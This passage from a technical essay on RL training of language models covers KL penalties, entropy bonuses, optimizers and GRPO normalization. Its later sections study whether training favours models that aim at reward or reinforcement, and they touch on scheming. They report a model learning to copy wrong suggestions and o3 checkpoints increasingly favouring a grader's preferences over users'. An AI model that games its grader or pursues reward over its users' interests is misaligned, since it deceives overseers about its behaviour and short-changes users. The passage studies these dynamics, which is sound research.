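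A correct KL formula can still fail in a fast training system, where slightly older copies of the policy write the answers. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes early tests in which answers kept getting longer without earning more reward. The penalty used K1 in the reward, which is the log-ratio of the current policy's probability for each token to that of the older copy that wrote it. This log-ratio is negative on average, so subtracting it adds to the reward. If it averages −0.001 per token and β is 0.05, a 10,000-token answer gains 0.5, half the reward for being correct. The report gives this as a working explanation for the longer answers, but it was not tested separately.

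### Recipes with and without the penalty

Many current recipes leave out the KL penalty. Of the ten group-based methods that Fontana and colleagues list, six have none, including DAPO, GSPO and CISPO. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics, while other domains benefit from different penalty strengths. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics questions, dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs.

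Removing the penalty is riskier when the samples are old or rewards are rare. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles, using answers from policies up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with either of the two sound versions. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's error rate rose during training when a small model was trained from scratch without a penalty and received only rare rewards at the end of an episode. The penalty in that paper pulled the policy toward the one that generated the batch, so it limited the size of each update more than the total change over training.

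### Entropy bonuses

A policy's entropy is the average of −log π(y), so it is zero when the policy always gives the same answer. A bonus of strength λ adds λ times the entropy to the objective. Apart from a constant that averages out, this gives each sampled answer an extra weight of

−λ · (log π(y) + H)

where H is the current entropy. For the three-answer policy, H is 1.03. With λ at 0.1, the extra weights are −0.034 for A, +0.017 for B and +0.058 for C. The bonus therefore pushes down the likeliest answer and pushes up the rarest, even though C has the lowest reward.

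An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every answer the same probability. This is a poor reference for a language model because nearly all random strings of tokens are nonsense. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, random text has an entropy of 11.9 nats per token. If the bonus is summed over a 1,000-token answer, a coefficient λ of 0.001 gives random text a bonus of 11.9, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

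Trainers add the bonus to prevent entropy collapse, the rapid loss of variety that slowed RAFT++ in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives a short formula for how entropy changes:

rate of change of entropy = −covariance( log π(y), rate of change of log π(y) )

Entropy falls when updates mostly raise the probability of answers that were already likely. In the three-answer example, the average update favoured B, which was not the most likely answer, and entropy rose from 1.030 to 1.033.

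Finding a good strength for the bonus is difficult. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without trouble at a strength of 0.001, but at 0.005 entropy exploded by step 40. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found that a stronger bonus raised accuracy on a hard problem set but lowered it on an easy one. At 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both. *What Broke & Why* argues that no fixed strength can work throughout a run, because the pressure toward collapse changes.

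Several methods adjust the strength of the entropy bonus during training. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) does this and also measures entropy over a smaller set of tokens, so that putting probability on nonsense tokens doesn't increase the bonus. It is unclear whether the bonus is necessary, since the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites strong results both with and without it.

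Theory predicts that entropy should fall fastest when likely tokens have high advantages, but *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two in real runs. The paper suggests this is because the theory assumes an optimizer that moves the parameters straight along the gradient, while the runs used a different one.

### How Adam rescales the gradient

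The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient g by a learning rate α and moves the parameters by the result. If all advantages double, so does the step. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each parameter. With the usual constants, and leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the rule is

m ← 0.9 · m + 0.1 · g

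v ← 0.999 · v + 0.001 · g²

step = α · m / (√v + ε)

The square root of v is a running estimate of the gradient's size, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling every reward doubles g and, eventually, both m and √v, so the step stays the same. Fontana and colleagues prove this for GRPO-style training with no KL term in the loss. With a KL term, doubling the rewards doubles only the reward's part of the gradient, which has the same effect as halving β.

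The cancellation takes time if the rewards change during a run. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been steady and then doubles.

| Updates after the change | Step relative to before |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 |
| 35 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.18 |
| 3,000 | 1.02 |

A run of a few hundred steps would end before Adam had adjusted. Adam's ε defaults to 10⁻⁸, but some reinforcement learning code uses 10⁻⁵. If typical gradients are much smaller than ε, then ε dominates the divisor, and doubling the rewards nearly doubles the step.

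Adam cancels only scaling that is common to all updates. Within a batch, a sample with twice the advantage still contributes twice as much to the gradient g. When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing them by the group's standard deviation at least doubles each sample's weight. Adam removes that common doubling in the long run, but the division still changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

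Adam also rescales each parameter's update separately. If one parameter's gradients are typically around 1 and another's around 0.01, SGD moves the first about 100 times as far, while Adam moves both by similar amounts. A habit that depends on parameters with small gradients can therefore gain more under Adam than its update weight suggests. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) treats the gradient as a force, this rescaling as a metric applied to the force, and momentum as a bias added to the result.

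### Momentum, gradient clipping and the learning rate

Momentum is the running average m. A batch contributes 10% of its gradient to m at its own step, 9% at the next and 8.1% after that. It takes ten steps for 65% of the gradient to reach the parameters. By then the policy has changed, and following the old gradient may no longer make the sampled answer more likely. When gradients are of similar size, about 90% of the weight in any step comes from earlier batches, so an answer can lose probability right after a batch that favoured it.

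Past gradients agree with new ones much less in reinforcement learning than in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the momentum accumulated from past gradients and the next gradient, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.997 in fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* describes turning momentum off for most of the model's weights, so that their updates depend only on the current batch, but does not compare this with other settings.

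Gradient-norm clipping limits the length of a batch's whole gradient before the optimizer uses it. If the length exceeds a threshold c, the software multiplies the gradient by c divided by the length, a rule that *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares to a fuse. With a threshold of 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth, and so does every sample's contribution. A lone success in a group of eight, with an advantage of 2.65, then counts like an advantage of 0.53. The same success keeps its full weight in a batch whose gradient length is below 1. If the software clipped every batch by the same factor, Adam would cancel the effect over time, so only the differences between batches have a lasting effect.

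One experiment with question-answering agents suggests that gradient clipping delays a decline in performance more than it prevents one. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025), PPO without gradient clipping collapsed soon after reaching its best score, while PPO with clipping declined later.

The learning rate multiplies the step after Adam's division, so Adam does not cancel it. Many schedules lower it over time. After three halvings, a sample moves the parameters an eighth as far as an identical sample did at the start. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for such a schedule because gradients become noisier late in training. With a constant rate of 10⁻⁶, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps. Their schedule uses an early jump in answer length to set the decay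 period, then halves the rate repeatedly until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. It stabilized training for this model and an 8-billion-parameter one, raised their best accuracy and kept their outputs more varied.

Early samples don't always have more influence on the finished model than later ones. At a constant learning rate, later updates can undo earlier ones. A falling learning rate makes early updates harder to undo, and those updates also affect which answers the policy samples later.

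### Do language models need Adam?

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models with SGD, SGD with momentum, and RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without momentum. They used GRPO on 35,000 math problems. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks, with answers limited to 8,000 tokens.

| Model | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
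| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

No optimizer is consistently best, and most of the differences are small. This is surprising because SGD usually does badly in pretraining, except with small batches, according to *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025). SGD needed a much larger learning rate, and for Qwen3-8B it noticeably changed only about 0.01% of the parameters, compared with roughly 10% for AdamW. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that many SGD updates are so small that they are lost to rounding, while Adam's division makes them large enough to change the parameters.

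The researchers expected Adam's separate scaling of each parameter to matter little, because the spread of √v across parameters was 22 times smaller in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning. But the √v values were also smaller, and Adam's effect depends on their relative spread, not their absolute spread. The large gap in how many parameters changed suggests that the scaling does affect which parts of the model are strengthened during training, even when test scores are about equal.

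Muon, a newer optimizer, goes further than Adam by keeping the directions in each weight matrix's gradient but making them all about equally strong. When Muon is used without momentum, as in ZAYA1-8B, the overall size of the gradient has no effect on the updates to these matrices. Gradient clipping therefore doesn't change the step, and a batch with a weak signal moves the matrices about as far as a batch with a strong one.

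This can be harmful when much of the gradient is noise. In *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved steadily on mathematics with AdamW, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero with Muon. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, got better results with Muon when training agents on simulated household tasks. With one variant of GRPO, a 0.5-billion-parameter model's success rate late in training was 55% with Muon and 29% with AdamW. But Muon's updates were 3.5 times as large, and the gain disappeared when they matched the update sizes. Comparisons of optimizers can therefore depend on how far each step moves the model.

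### Which preferences a policy could act on

If β is 0.05, the penalty is part of the reward and the checker gives 1 for a correct answer, two correct answers with log-ratios of 2 and 12 earn totals of 0.9 and 0.4. A policy that aims for the checker's reward is indifferent between them, while one that aims for reinforcement prefers the first. It would still prefer an answer with a log-ratio of 2 to the correct answer with a log-ratio of 12 if the former had only a 60% chance of being correct, because its expected total would be 0.5. With K3 in the loss, this preference would be far weaker. An entropy bonus would instead favour answers that the policy rarely gives.

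The policy has some control over these terms because it produces the answer, but it can't consult the reference model. It might still predict that ordinary phrasing is closer to that model than an unusual format learned during training. A preference for answers with a low log-ratio also limits itself, because an answer's log-ratio rises as the policy gives it more often. If the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time and the policy always gives it, the log-ratio is 4.6.

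A policy aiming for reinforcement would also do better if its good answers fell in batches with small gradients and in early steps, but it could do little about either. The software computes the gradient's length only after all the answers are finished, and the length depends on many other samples. The policy might infer the stage of training from the difficulty of the prompts, but it can't choose when a prompt arrives. Gradient clipping and the learning rate multiply the weights of all its possible answers by the same positive number, so they don't change which answer is best. They could matter if good answers took effort that the policy could save for steps where that number was larger. Momentum and Adam's scaling can change how much different answers gain relative to each other, but to predict this, the policy would need to know the optimizer's running averages for billions of parameters.

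When the KL penalty is part of the reward, the two aims are harder to tell apart. The checker gives the answer with a log-ratio of 12 a reward of 1, but the software computes the advantage from 0.4, and a training log may record either number as the reward. A policy that aims for the second number avoids this answer, as does one that aims for reinforcement, so this choice doesn't distinguish them. An experiment that tests whether a model seeks reward therefore needs to specify which number counts as the reward. This problem doesn't arise when the penalty is in the loss, because it is never part of a score.

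## Does more reward always bring more reinforcement?

Reward here means the checker's score, before any KL penalty. If one sample's reward rises while its text, the other samples and the policy stay the same, the training method determines whether its update weight also rises. Even if the weight rises, the sample's probability may fall.

### The advantage as a function of the lead

In GRPO, the answer follows from the group's mean and standard deviation. Let m and v be the mean and variance of the other G − 1 rewards, and let d be the sample's lead, r − m. The group mean lies d/G above m, so the sample lies ((G − 1)/G) · d above the group mean. The group's variance combines the spread among the other samples with their distance from this one:

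σ² = ((G − 1)/G) · v + ((G − 1)/G²) · d²

Dividing the distance by σ and simplifying gives

advantage = √(G − 1) · d / √(d² + G · v)

If v is positive, the advantage always rises with d, because its slope, √(G − 1) · G · v / (d² + G · v)^(3/2), is positive. But d/√(d² + G · v) never reaches 1, so the advantage stays below √(G − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of eight. If the other samples all score the same, v is zero, and the advantage is √(G − 1) when d is positive and −√(G − 1) when d is negative, regardless of its size.

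| Lead in a group of eight | Mean subtracted only | Divided by the spread, others' standard deviation 0.1 | Divided by the spread, others all equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.55 | 2.65 |

With division by σ, doubling the lead from 0.5 to 1 raises the weight by only 11%, instead of doubling it, when the other rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1. Implementations add a small constant to σ, but this hardly softens the jump in weight between a tie and a small lead. With a constant of one millionth, a lead of 0.001 over seven equal rewards still gets a weight of 2.64.

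*TreeRPO* (2025) divides each reward's difference from the group mean, μ, by μ(1 − μ) rather than by the standard deviation, to stop small differences in reward from counting as much as large ones. But a small difference still counts heavily when all the other samples score zero. In a group of eight, a sample with even a tiny positive reward then gets an advantage of about 7.

### A small bonus that took over training

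*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how dividing by the spread of rewards in a group can harm training. Wang trained Qwen3 models as agents on simulated household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. A bonus for predicting the next observation could add at most 0.1 over a whole attempt. When every attempt in a group failed, rewards differed only because of this bonus and a similarly small penalty for invalid actions, and dividing by the spread turned those small differences into full-sized advantages.

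The software normalized over all the steps of four attempts, up to 200 values, so an advantage could not exceed about 14. The measured advantages reached 5 to 9. Shrinking the bonus to a third or a tenth of its original size made no clear difference, and the success rate ended at 1% or less at all three sizes. The agents had learned to predict their observations almost perfectly without learning to solve the tasks. Removing only the division from the normalization restored the success rate to the level of training without the bonus. Wang adds that a bonus must also be exploitable to cause this kind of collapse.

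Noise in the reward can have the same effect. Li and colleagues found that leaving out the division improved results when a reward model gave dense, noisy scores, but made little difference with exact right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics.

### Four properties a training method can have

"More reward brings more reinforcement" can mean that (1) the update weight never falls as the reward rises, (2) it always rises, (3) it rises without limit, or (4) an answer with a higher expected reward has a higher expected weight. Subtracting the group mean satisfies all four. A threshold filter satisfies only the first, because a better score doesn't raise the weight of an answer that already passes. Ranking within the group also satisfies only the first, and in *GOPO* (2026) it keeps every advantage between −2 and 2.

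If an answer's weight is a linear function of its reward, its expected weight depends only on its expected reward. GRPO's curve flattens at both ends, so answers with the same expected reward can have different expected weights. Suppose the other answers' rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1. An answer certain to beat their mean by 0.5 has an advantage of 2.30, while one with equal chances of beating it by 0 or 1 has an average advantage of 1.27. If the answers trail by those amounts instead, the averages are −2.30 and −1.27. A policy that aims for reinforcement should therefore prefer the certain answer when it is ahead and the gamble when it is behind.

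If the reward can only be 0 or 1, any rule for converting reward into weight can be drawn as a straight line, because it has only two points. The expected weight then follows the chance of success if each sample's outcome is independent of the others'. When all samples face the same random outcome, the line can be steeper for one outcome than for another, which is how dividing by the spread of the rewards produced overconfident forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec found no overconfidence with PPO or leave-one-out baselines. Clipping did not cause it either, even with a limit of 0.001 and ten updates per batch.

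However, clipping can break the most basic property by letting a smaller advantage produce more reinforcement than a larger one. In the earlier clipping example, a token with an advantage of 2 stopped gaining after two updates, when its probability ratio reached 1.21 and passed the limit of 1.2. With an advantage of 1.8, the ratio is only 1.19 after two updates, so the token gets a third, which raises the ratio to 1.30.

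The table applies the four tests to each method, assuming graded rewards. The last column shows where a reward-aiming policy and a reinforcement-aiming policy would choose differently.

| Method | Never falls | Always rises | No ceiling | Follows expected reward | Where the two aims differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nowhere |
| Group mean or leave-one-out baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Picking an easy or a hard prompt |
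| Whitening over a large batch | Yes | Yes | No, but the ceiling is remote | Nearly | Almost nowhere |
| Group mean and spread, with or without unanimous groups | Yes | Unless the others tie | No | No | Gambles, forecasts, effort across prompts |
| Ranks within a group | Yes | No | No | No | Improving a sure winner |
| DPO pairs | Yes | No | No | No | Improving a sure winner, resembling the loser |
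| Threshold filter | Yes | No | No | No | Improving a sure pass, gambling on a pass |
| Best-of-n with imitation | Yes | No | No | No | A risky answer or a safe one |
| Division by answer length | At equal length | At equal length | Yes | At equal length | Skipping a useful check, padding a failure |
| PPO and GRPO clipping | Not always | No | No | No | Gambling on a very high reward |
| CISPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Almost nowhere |
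| KL penalty | At equal log-ratio | At equal log-ratio | Yes | At equal log-ratio | Ordinary or unusual phrasing |
| Entropy bonus | At equal probability | At equal probability | Yes | At equal probability | Common or rare answers |
| Rewards linked within a group | Unless the others gain too | Unless the others gain too | Yes | No | Sabotage, copying the common answer |
| Gradient-norm clipping | Nearly always | Nearly always | No | Nearly | Nothing the policy can act on |

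### Why a positive weight may not raise the probability

In a softmax with a separate logit for each answer, as *ExPO* (2025) notes, raising one logit lowers the probability of every other answer.

Suppose answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The trainer draws a group of four answers and gets A once, B twice and C once. B gets a reward of 1 and C gets 0. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and takes a step of size 1. The table shows the result for three possible rewards for A.

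| Reward of A | Weight of A | Weight of each B | Weight of C | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.025 | +0.325 | −0.675 | 0.095 |
| 0.8 | +0.100 | +0.300 | −0.700 | 0.098 |
| 1.0 | +0.250 | +0.250 | −0.750 | 0.103 |

With a reward of 0.7 or 0.8, A has a positive weight but loses probability to B. The push on each logit is the total weight of that answer's samples divided by four. An answer gains probability only if its push exceeds the average push across all answers, weighted by their probabilities. At a reward of 0.8, A's push is 0.025, below the average of 0.04. A higher reward still leaves A with more probability than a lower one would. For small steps, this is always true with separate logits and group centring, unless all the samples are the same answer.

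A rare correct answer can also lose probability when it earns the same reward as a common one. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers is proportional to the difference between their probabilities, so the more common one's lead grows on average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and four wrong ones have 0.1 each. With the true success rate as the baseline, the average update raises the common correct answer to 0.560 and lowers the rare one to 0.095. In a small simulation with three correct answers that began equally likely, GRPO settled on whichever one got ahead by chance.

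In a language model, answers also share parameters, and a higher reward can then lower the sample's own probability. Let g be the gradient of the sample's log-probability and ḡ the average gradient over the group. With group centring, raising the sample's reward by δ adds δ to its own advantage, then subtracts δ/G from every sample's, including its own. To a first approximation, the resulting change in its log-probability is proportional to

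δ · (|g|² − g · ḡ)

This is negative when g · ḡ exceeds |g|², much like the condition for likelihood displacement in preference pairs.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* measured how a single GRPO update changes the likelihood of correct answers. For each mathematics question, the researchers sampled eight answers, updated a fresh copy of the model, and compared the correct answers' log-probabilities before and after. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, correct answers to a significant share of the questions became less likely. Setting the negative weights on wrong answers to zero made the gains much larger, often several times as large on the questions where correct answers had gained least. Wrong answers to those questions were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. In a full training run, however, removing the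 negative weights lowered average performance by 1.3%, so they were useful overall.

The effect can extend to a whole group. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* shows that the average change in log-probability over a group is proportional to the sum of A_j · c_j, where A_j is a sample's advantage and c_j is the average inner product of its gradient with the gradients in the group. Suppose four correct answers each have an advantage of +1 and a c_j of 1, while four wrong answers each have an advantage of −1 and a c_j of 1.5. The sum is −2, so the group's average log-probability falls. In training on household and shopping tasks, where correct and wrong attempts were very similar inside the model, the probability of correct attempts fell and the policy's outputs became more erratic. Adding a loss that separated correct from wrong attempts raised one Llama model's success rate from 0% to 79.69%.

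### Is it only a matter of size?

A sceptic could argue that the reward still sets the average direction of training, and that normalizing, ranking and filtering change only the size of the updates. Davis and Recht compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between logistic and hinge loss in classification, two losses that give comparable classifiers given enough data.

Their proof also gives the conditions under which the reply is correct. Suppose rewards are right-or-wrong and s of the other samples are correct. Let b_s be the weight that the sample gets if it is correct, and a_s the weight it gets if it is wrong. The average update on the prompt is then

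(average of b_s − a_s over the possible values of s) · ∇p

where p is the success rate. Training therefore pushes p upward if a correct answer never gets less weight than a wrong one would have got, and sometimes gets more. GRPO always meets this condition. In a group of eight, the difference is 2.65 when the other seven answers are all correct and 1.77 when three or four of them are.

The sceptic is therefore right about baselines, division by the spread, discarded unanimous groups and pass-or-fail filters, provided that rewards mark answers as either right or wrong, samples are independent and nothing is divided by length. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) likewise treats division by the spread as an adaptive step size. The learning rate also changes only the size of a step. Adam's scaling changes the step's direction in parameter space, but if its divisors are fixed and it uses no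 momentum, a small step computed from the average gradient still improves the objective.

The size of each prompt's weight still matters when prompts compete. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) computes advantages from a softmax over the group's rewards, with a temperature that sets how much hard prompts count. At a temperature of 0.5 in large groups, prompts with success rates (p) of 5% and 95% get weights of 4.8 and 0.9, while GRPO gives both 4.6. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that multiplying GRPO's weights by the group's share of wrong answers also shifts emphasis to hard prompts. The objective then becomes arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)), which still rises with p.

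The reply fails for rules that distort graded or random rewards. Division by the spread, ranking, thresholds and best-of-n can all push a policy toward an answer with a lower average reward. The reply also fails for length division, KL penalties and entropy bonuses, which favor some answers on grounds other than reward, and for clipping, which can push the policy in one direction on average even when the rewards are random.

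When an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, the training update may not correspond to any objective. Gao and colleagues prove this for GRPO with more than two samples and a bonus that multiplies an answer's quality by its distance from the others. Part of the update then favours answers that shift reward from the other answers to themselves without changing the group's total, and this part is not the gradient of any function of the policy. Adding more prompts to each batch reduces noise but does not remove the error, which ranged from 39% to 86% of the true gradient in their exact calculations.

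## Would training favour a policy that tracks reinforcement?

The examples so far show what a reinforcement-aiming policy would choose if one existed. Whether training would produce one is a separate question. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research gives a reason to think it might, in an argument about return, the sum of later rewards that training credits to an action. It has four steps:

1. Training strengthens a way of thinking to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training strengthens.
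2. In the simplest policy gradient methods, training strengthens an action in proportion to its return. The reward on the episode has an effect only through the return.
3. The two can differ, for example when an overseer adds an approval score to a single action's return.
4. Where they differ, training strengthens a policy that follows return more than one that follows reward.

For the second step, Mallen writes that return "screens off" selection from reward. In statistics, this means that once the return is known, the reward adds no information about selection.

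If the argument favours tracking return over reward, it should also favour tracking reinforcement over return. Under a filter with a threshold of 0.6, answers with returns of 0.7 and 1 get the same update weight, so the difference in return has no effect. An answer with a positive weight can also lose probability, so the actual change in probability is closer than the update weight to what training selects.

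Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that training pushes towards a policy that tracks reinforcement, not that training will produce one. Mallen thinks several kinds of motive could do about equally well in training, including a patchwork of narrow motives that together produce well-reinforced behaviour. Which one emerges would then depend on other things, such as how simple each motive is.

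### The Price equation for one update

In 1970, George Price published an equation for how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues derive the same equation for a training update. Let s be an answer's trait score, such as 1 if it cites a source and 0 if it does not. Let ω be the factor by which the update multiplies the answer's probability. The new probability is then ω · π, and

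change in the average trait = Σ ω · π · s − Σ π · s = mean(ω · s) − mean(ω) · mean(s) = covariance(ω, s)

The means are over the old policy's answers. The second step works because ω averages 1.

In the three-answer example from the first section, the average update multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 0.951, 1.127 and 0.932. B and C cite a source, so mean(ω · s) is 0.3 × 1.127 + 0.2 × 0.932 = 0.525. Subtracting the old share, 0.5, gives the rise of 0.025 found earlier.

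Some traits are properties of the model's internal activity, so an update can change their scores even when the text stays the same. The full equation therefore has a second term, the average of ω times the change in score, which biologists call transmission.

The equation does not include reward. The factor ω is reinforcement written as a ratio, so a trait spreads when it is positively correlated with reinforcement, regardless of how it correlates with reward. In the rain example, half the samples forecast 70% and half forecast 90%. Forecasting 90% has a covariance of −0.01 with the reward. But after division by the spread, its covariance with the update weight is +0.2, so training makes it more common.

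This makes Mallen's second step exact but doesn't supply the policy his fourth step requires. Training can only redistribute probability among answers the policy already gives. In the artificial policy that Soubki and colleagues trained, a trait absent from every answer could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

### A habit that spread at the expense of reward

Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the spread or decline of a trait that the reward does not explicitly target. To produce it, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question.

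They varied how often the suggestion was correct during training and ran each condition three times. They then tested the models on 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, to see whether changing the suggestion changed a model's answer.

| Correct suggestions in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
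| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a model that guesses is right 25% of the time, so at first copying earns more reward than guessing only if the suggestions are right more than 25% of the time. But the models trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, while a model that always copies is right only as often as the suggestions are. In five runs, training therefore led to copying, which earned less reward than doing the arithmetic would have.

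The habit probably lasted partly because groups were unanimous. All eight answers to a question come from the same prompt, so if the model always copies, they all get the same reward and every advantage is zero. This is a problem for Mallen's fourth step, because it shows that training can stop at an early habit even when the model could learn a better disposition.

Estimates from the covariances matched the final change in suggestion-following to within 0.016 on average. Since the Price equation is an identity, this mainly confirms that a few samples are enough to estimate the covariances. The estimates use each answer's probability before and after the update, so they can only explain a change that has already happened.

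A second experiment followed 15 features of a 2-billion-parameter model's internal activity while GRPO trained the model on grade-school mathematics. Features that initially tended to accompany correct answers generally became more active, and those that accompanied wrong answers became less active. Most of this change came within the first five updates, although accuracy kept improving after that.

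### How quickly a rare disposition could spread

Forecasting changes in behaviour requires a rule that connects them to rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several organizations, proposes a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They aim to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

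*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule for GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a share f of the samples and has a mean advantage of A, each batch adds c · f · A to the logarithm of its weight, where c is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose the behaviour's rewards lie g standard deviations above the alternatives. Its mean advantage is then (1 − f) · g, so the behaviour gains c · f(1 − f) · g and the alternatives lose as much:

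change in log-odds per batch = 2c · f(1 − f) · g

The report compared predictions made before reinforcement learning with the actual gains in 318 training runs. It found that a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage together gave more accurate predictions.

The rule also gives a rough estimate of how long a reinforcement-aiming disposition would take to displace a reward-aiming one. The table shows the number of batches until the reinforcement-aiming disposition accounts for half the samples, to two significant figures. The calculation assumes that c is 0.1 and that this disposition leads by one standard deviation wherever the two choose differently.

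| Starting share | They differ on every prompt | They differ on one prompt in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67 | 6,600 |
| 1% | 540 | 54,000 |
| 0.1% | 5,100 | 510,000 |

A tenfold rarer disposition takes eight to nine times as long to spread, because few samples show it and each batch therefore increases it only slightly. The constant is arbitrary, but it does not affect the ratios between the entries. A disposition that starts rare and seldom makes a difference might not spread noticeably in a run of a few thousand updates.

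The rule treats each behaviour as a separate option, but in a real model all behaviours share parameters. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) accounts for this by adapting an equation that Russell Lande introduced in quantitative genetics. Lande's equation multiplies the strength of selection on each trait by a matrix of how the traits vary together, so selection on one trait also changes others. In the version for language models, the policy's structure before training determines how strongly it responds in each direction. With measurements taken before training, the adapted equation correctly predicted whether answers would at first get longer or shorter in all three settings tested.

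### Objections to the argument, and how far the replies go

Most language-model training gives a single reward at the end, and Mallen accepts that return and reward coincide in that case. The update weight can still differ from both, as in the rain example, which has one reward per answer. But when rewards are right-or-wrong, samples are independent and nothing is divided by length, the answer with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected weight. Much training on mathematics and code meets these conditions. Any pressure to aim at reinforcement must therefore come mainly from graded scores, judges that compare answers, penalties and the other exceptions, or from choices about where to direct effort.

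A policy also has no access to the other samples in its group or the state of the optimizer. Mallen replies that habits can replace most of the reasoning. The overconfident forecasters that Bereket and Leskovec trained support this, because their training did not require any knowledge of standard deviations.

However, this reply supports only part of the conclusion. A habit of overconfidence suits one training method. If the next run stopped dividing by the spread, the habit would persist until updates removed it, while a policy aiming at reinforcement would change its forecasts as soon as it learned of the switch. Such habits amount to the patchwork of narrow motives that Mallen lists as an alternative.

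The differences also vary between training rules. Best-of-n with imitation favours risky answers, while dividing by the spread favours the certain answer when a sample is ahead of its group and the gamble when it is behind. No fixed habit would do well under all these rules. A policy that worked out the rule each time would gain under every one of them, which could favour a general aim of tracking reinforcement, but prompts rarely reveal which rule applies. Coding tasks often contain clear signs of what the grader checks, such as unit tests, so a policy that aims at reward has much more information to use.

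General aims may also have an advantage because every environment can strengthen them. *Physics of RL* explores this in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety in the training environments makes reasoning about reward dominate by the end, even when it starts out very rare.

This helps a reward-aiming policy about as much as a reinforcement-aiming one. The reinforcement-aiming policy also has to reason from the score to the update, which gives it no advantage when that extra step doesn't change its answer. Mallen argues that scheming, in which a model performs well in training for the sake of some later goal, may fade for a similar reason, because training never uses part of the reasoning behind it. Reasoning about updates could also fade in any run where it seldom changes the answer.

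### What experiments on reward-seeking measured

Højmark and colleagues studied the nearby question of whether training makes models follow their graders. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it to please the grader, or because it infers that users like it too. They therefore taught each copy of a model two opposing claims, for example that the grader prefers one style and users prefer the other. A second copy learned the reverse. Each copy trained on about 9,200 invented documents, such as blog posts, memos and academic papers. The measure was

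grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users do not − rate when users prefer it and the grader does not

The experiment used three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Covering every pair of parties required training 36 copies of each of four checkpoints from the o3 run.

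The average gap in favour of the grader across 14 coding evaluations grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between the other parties stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on the promise-keeping test described earlier, but the evidence was mixed on two other evaluations.

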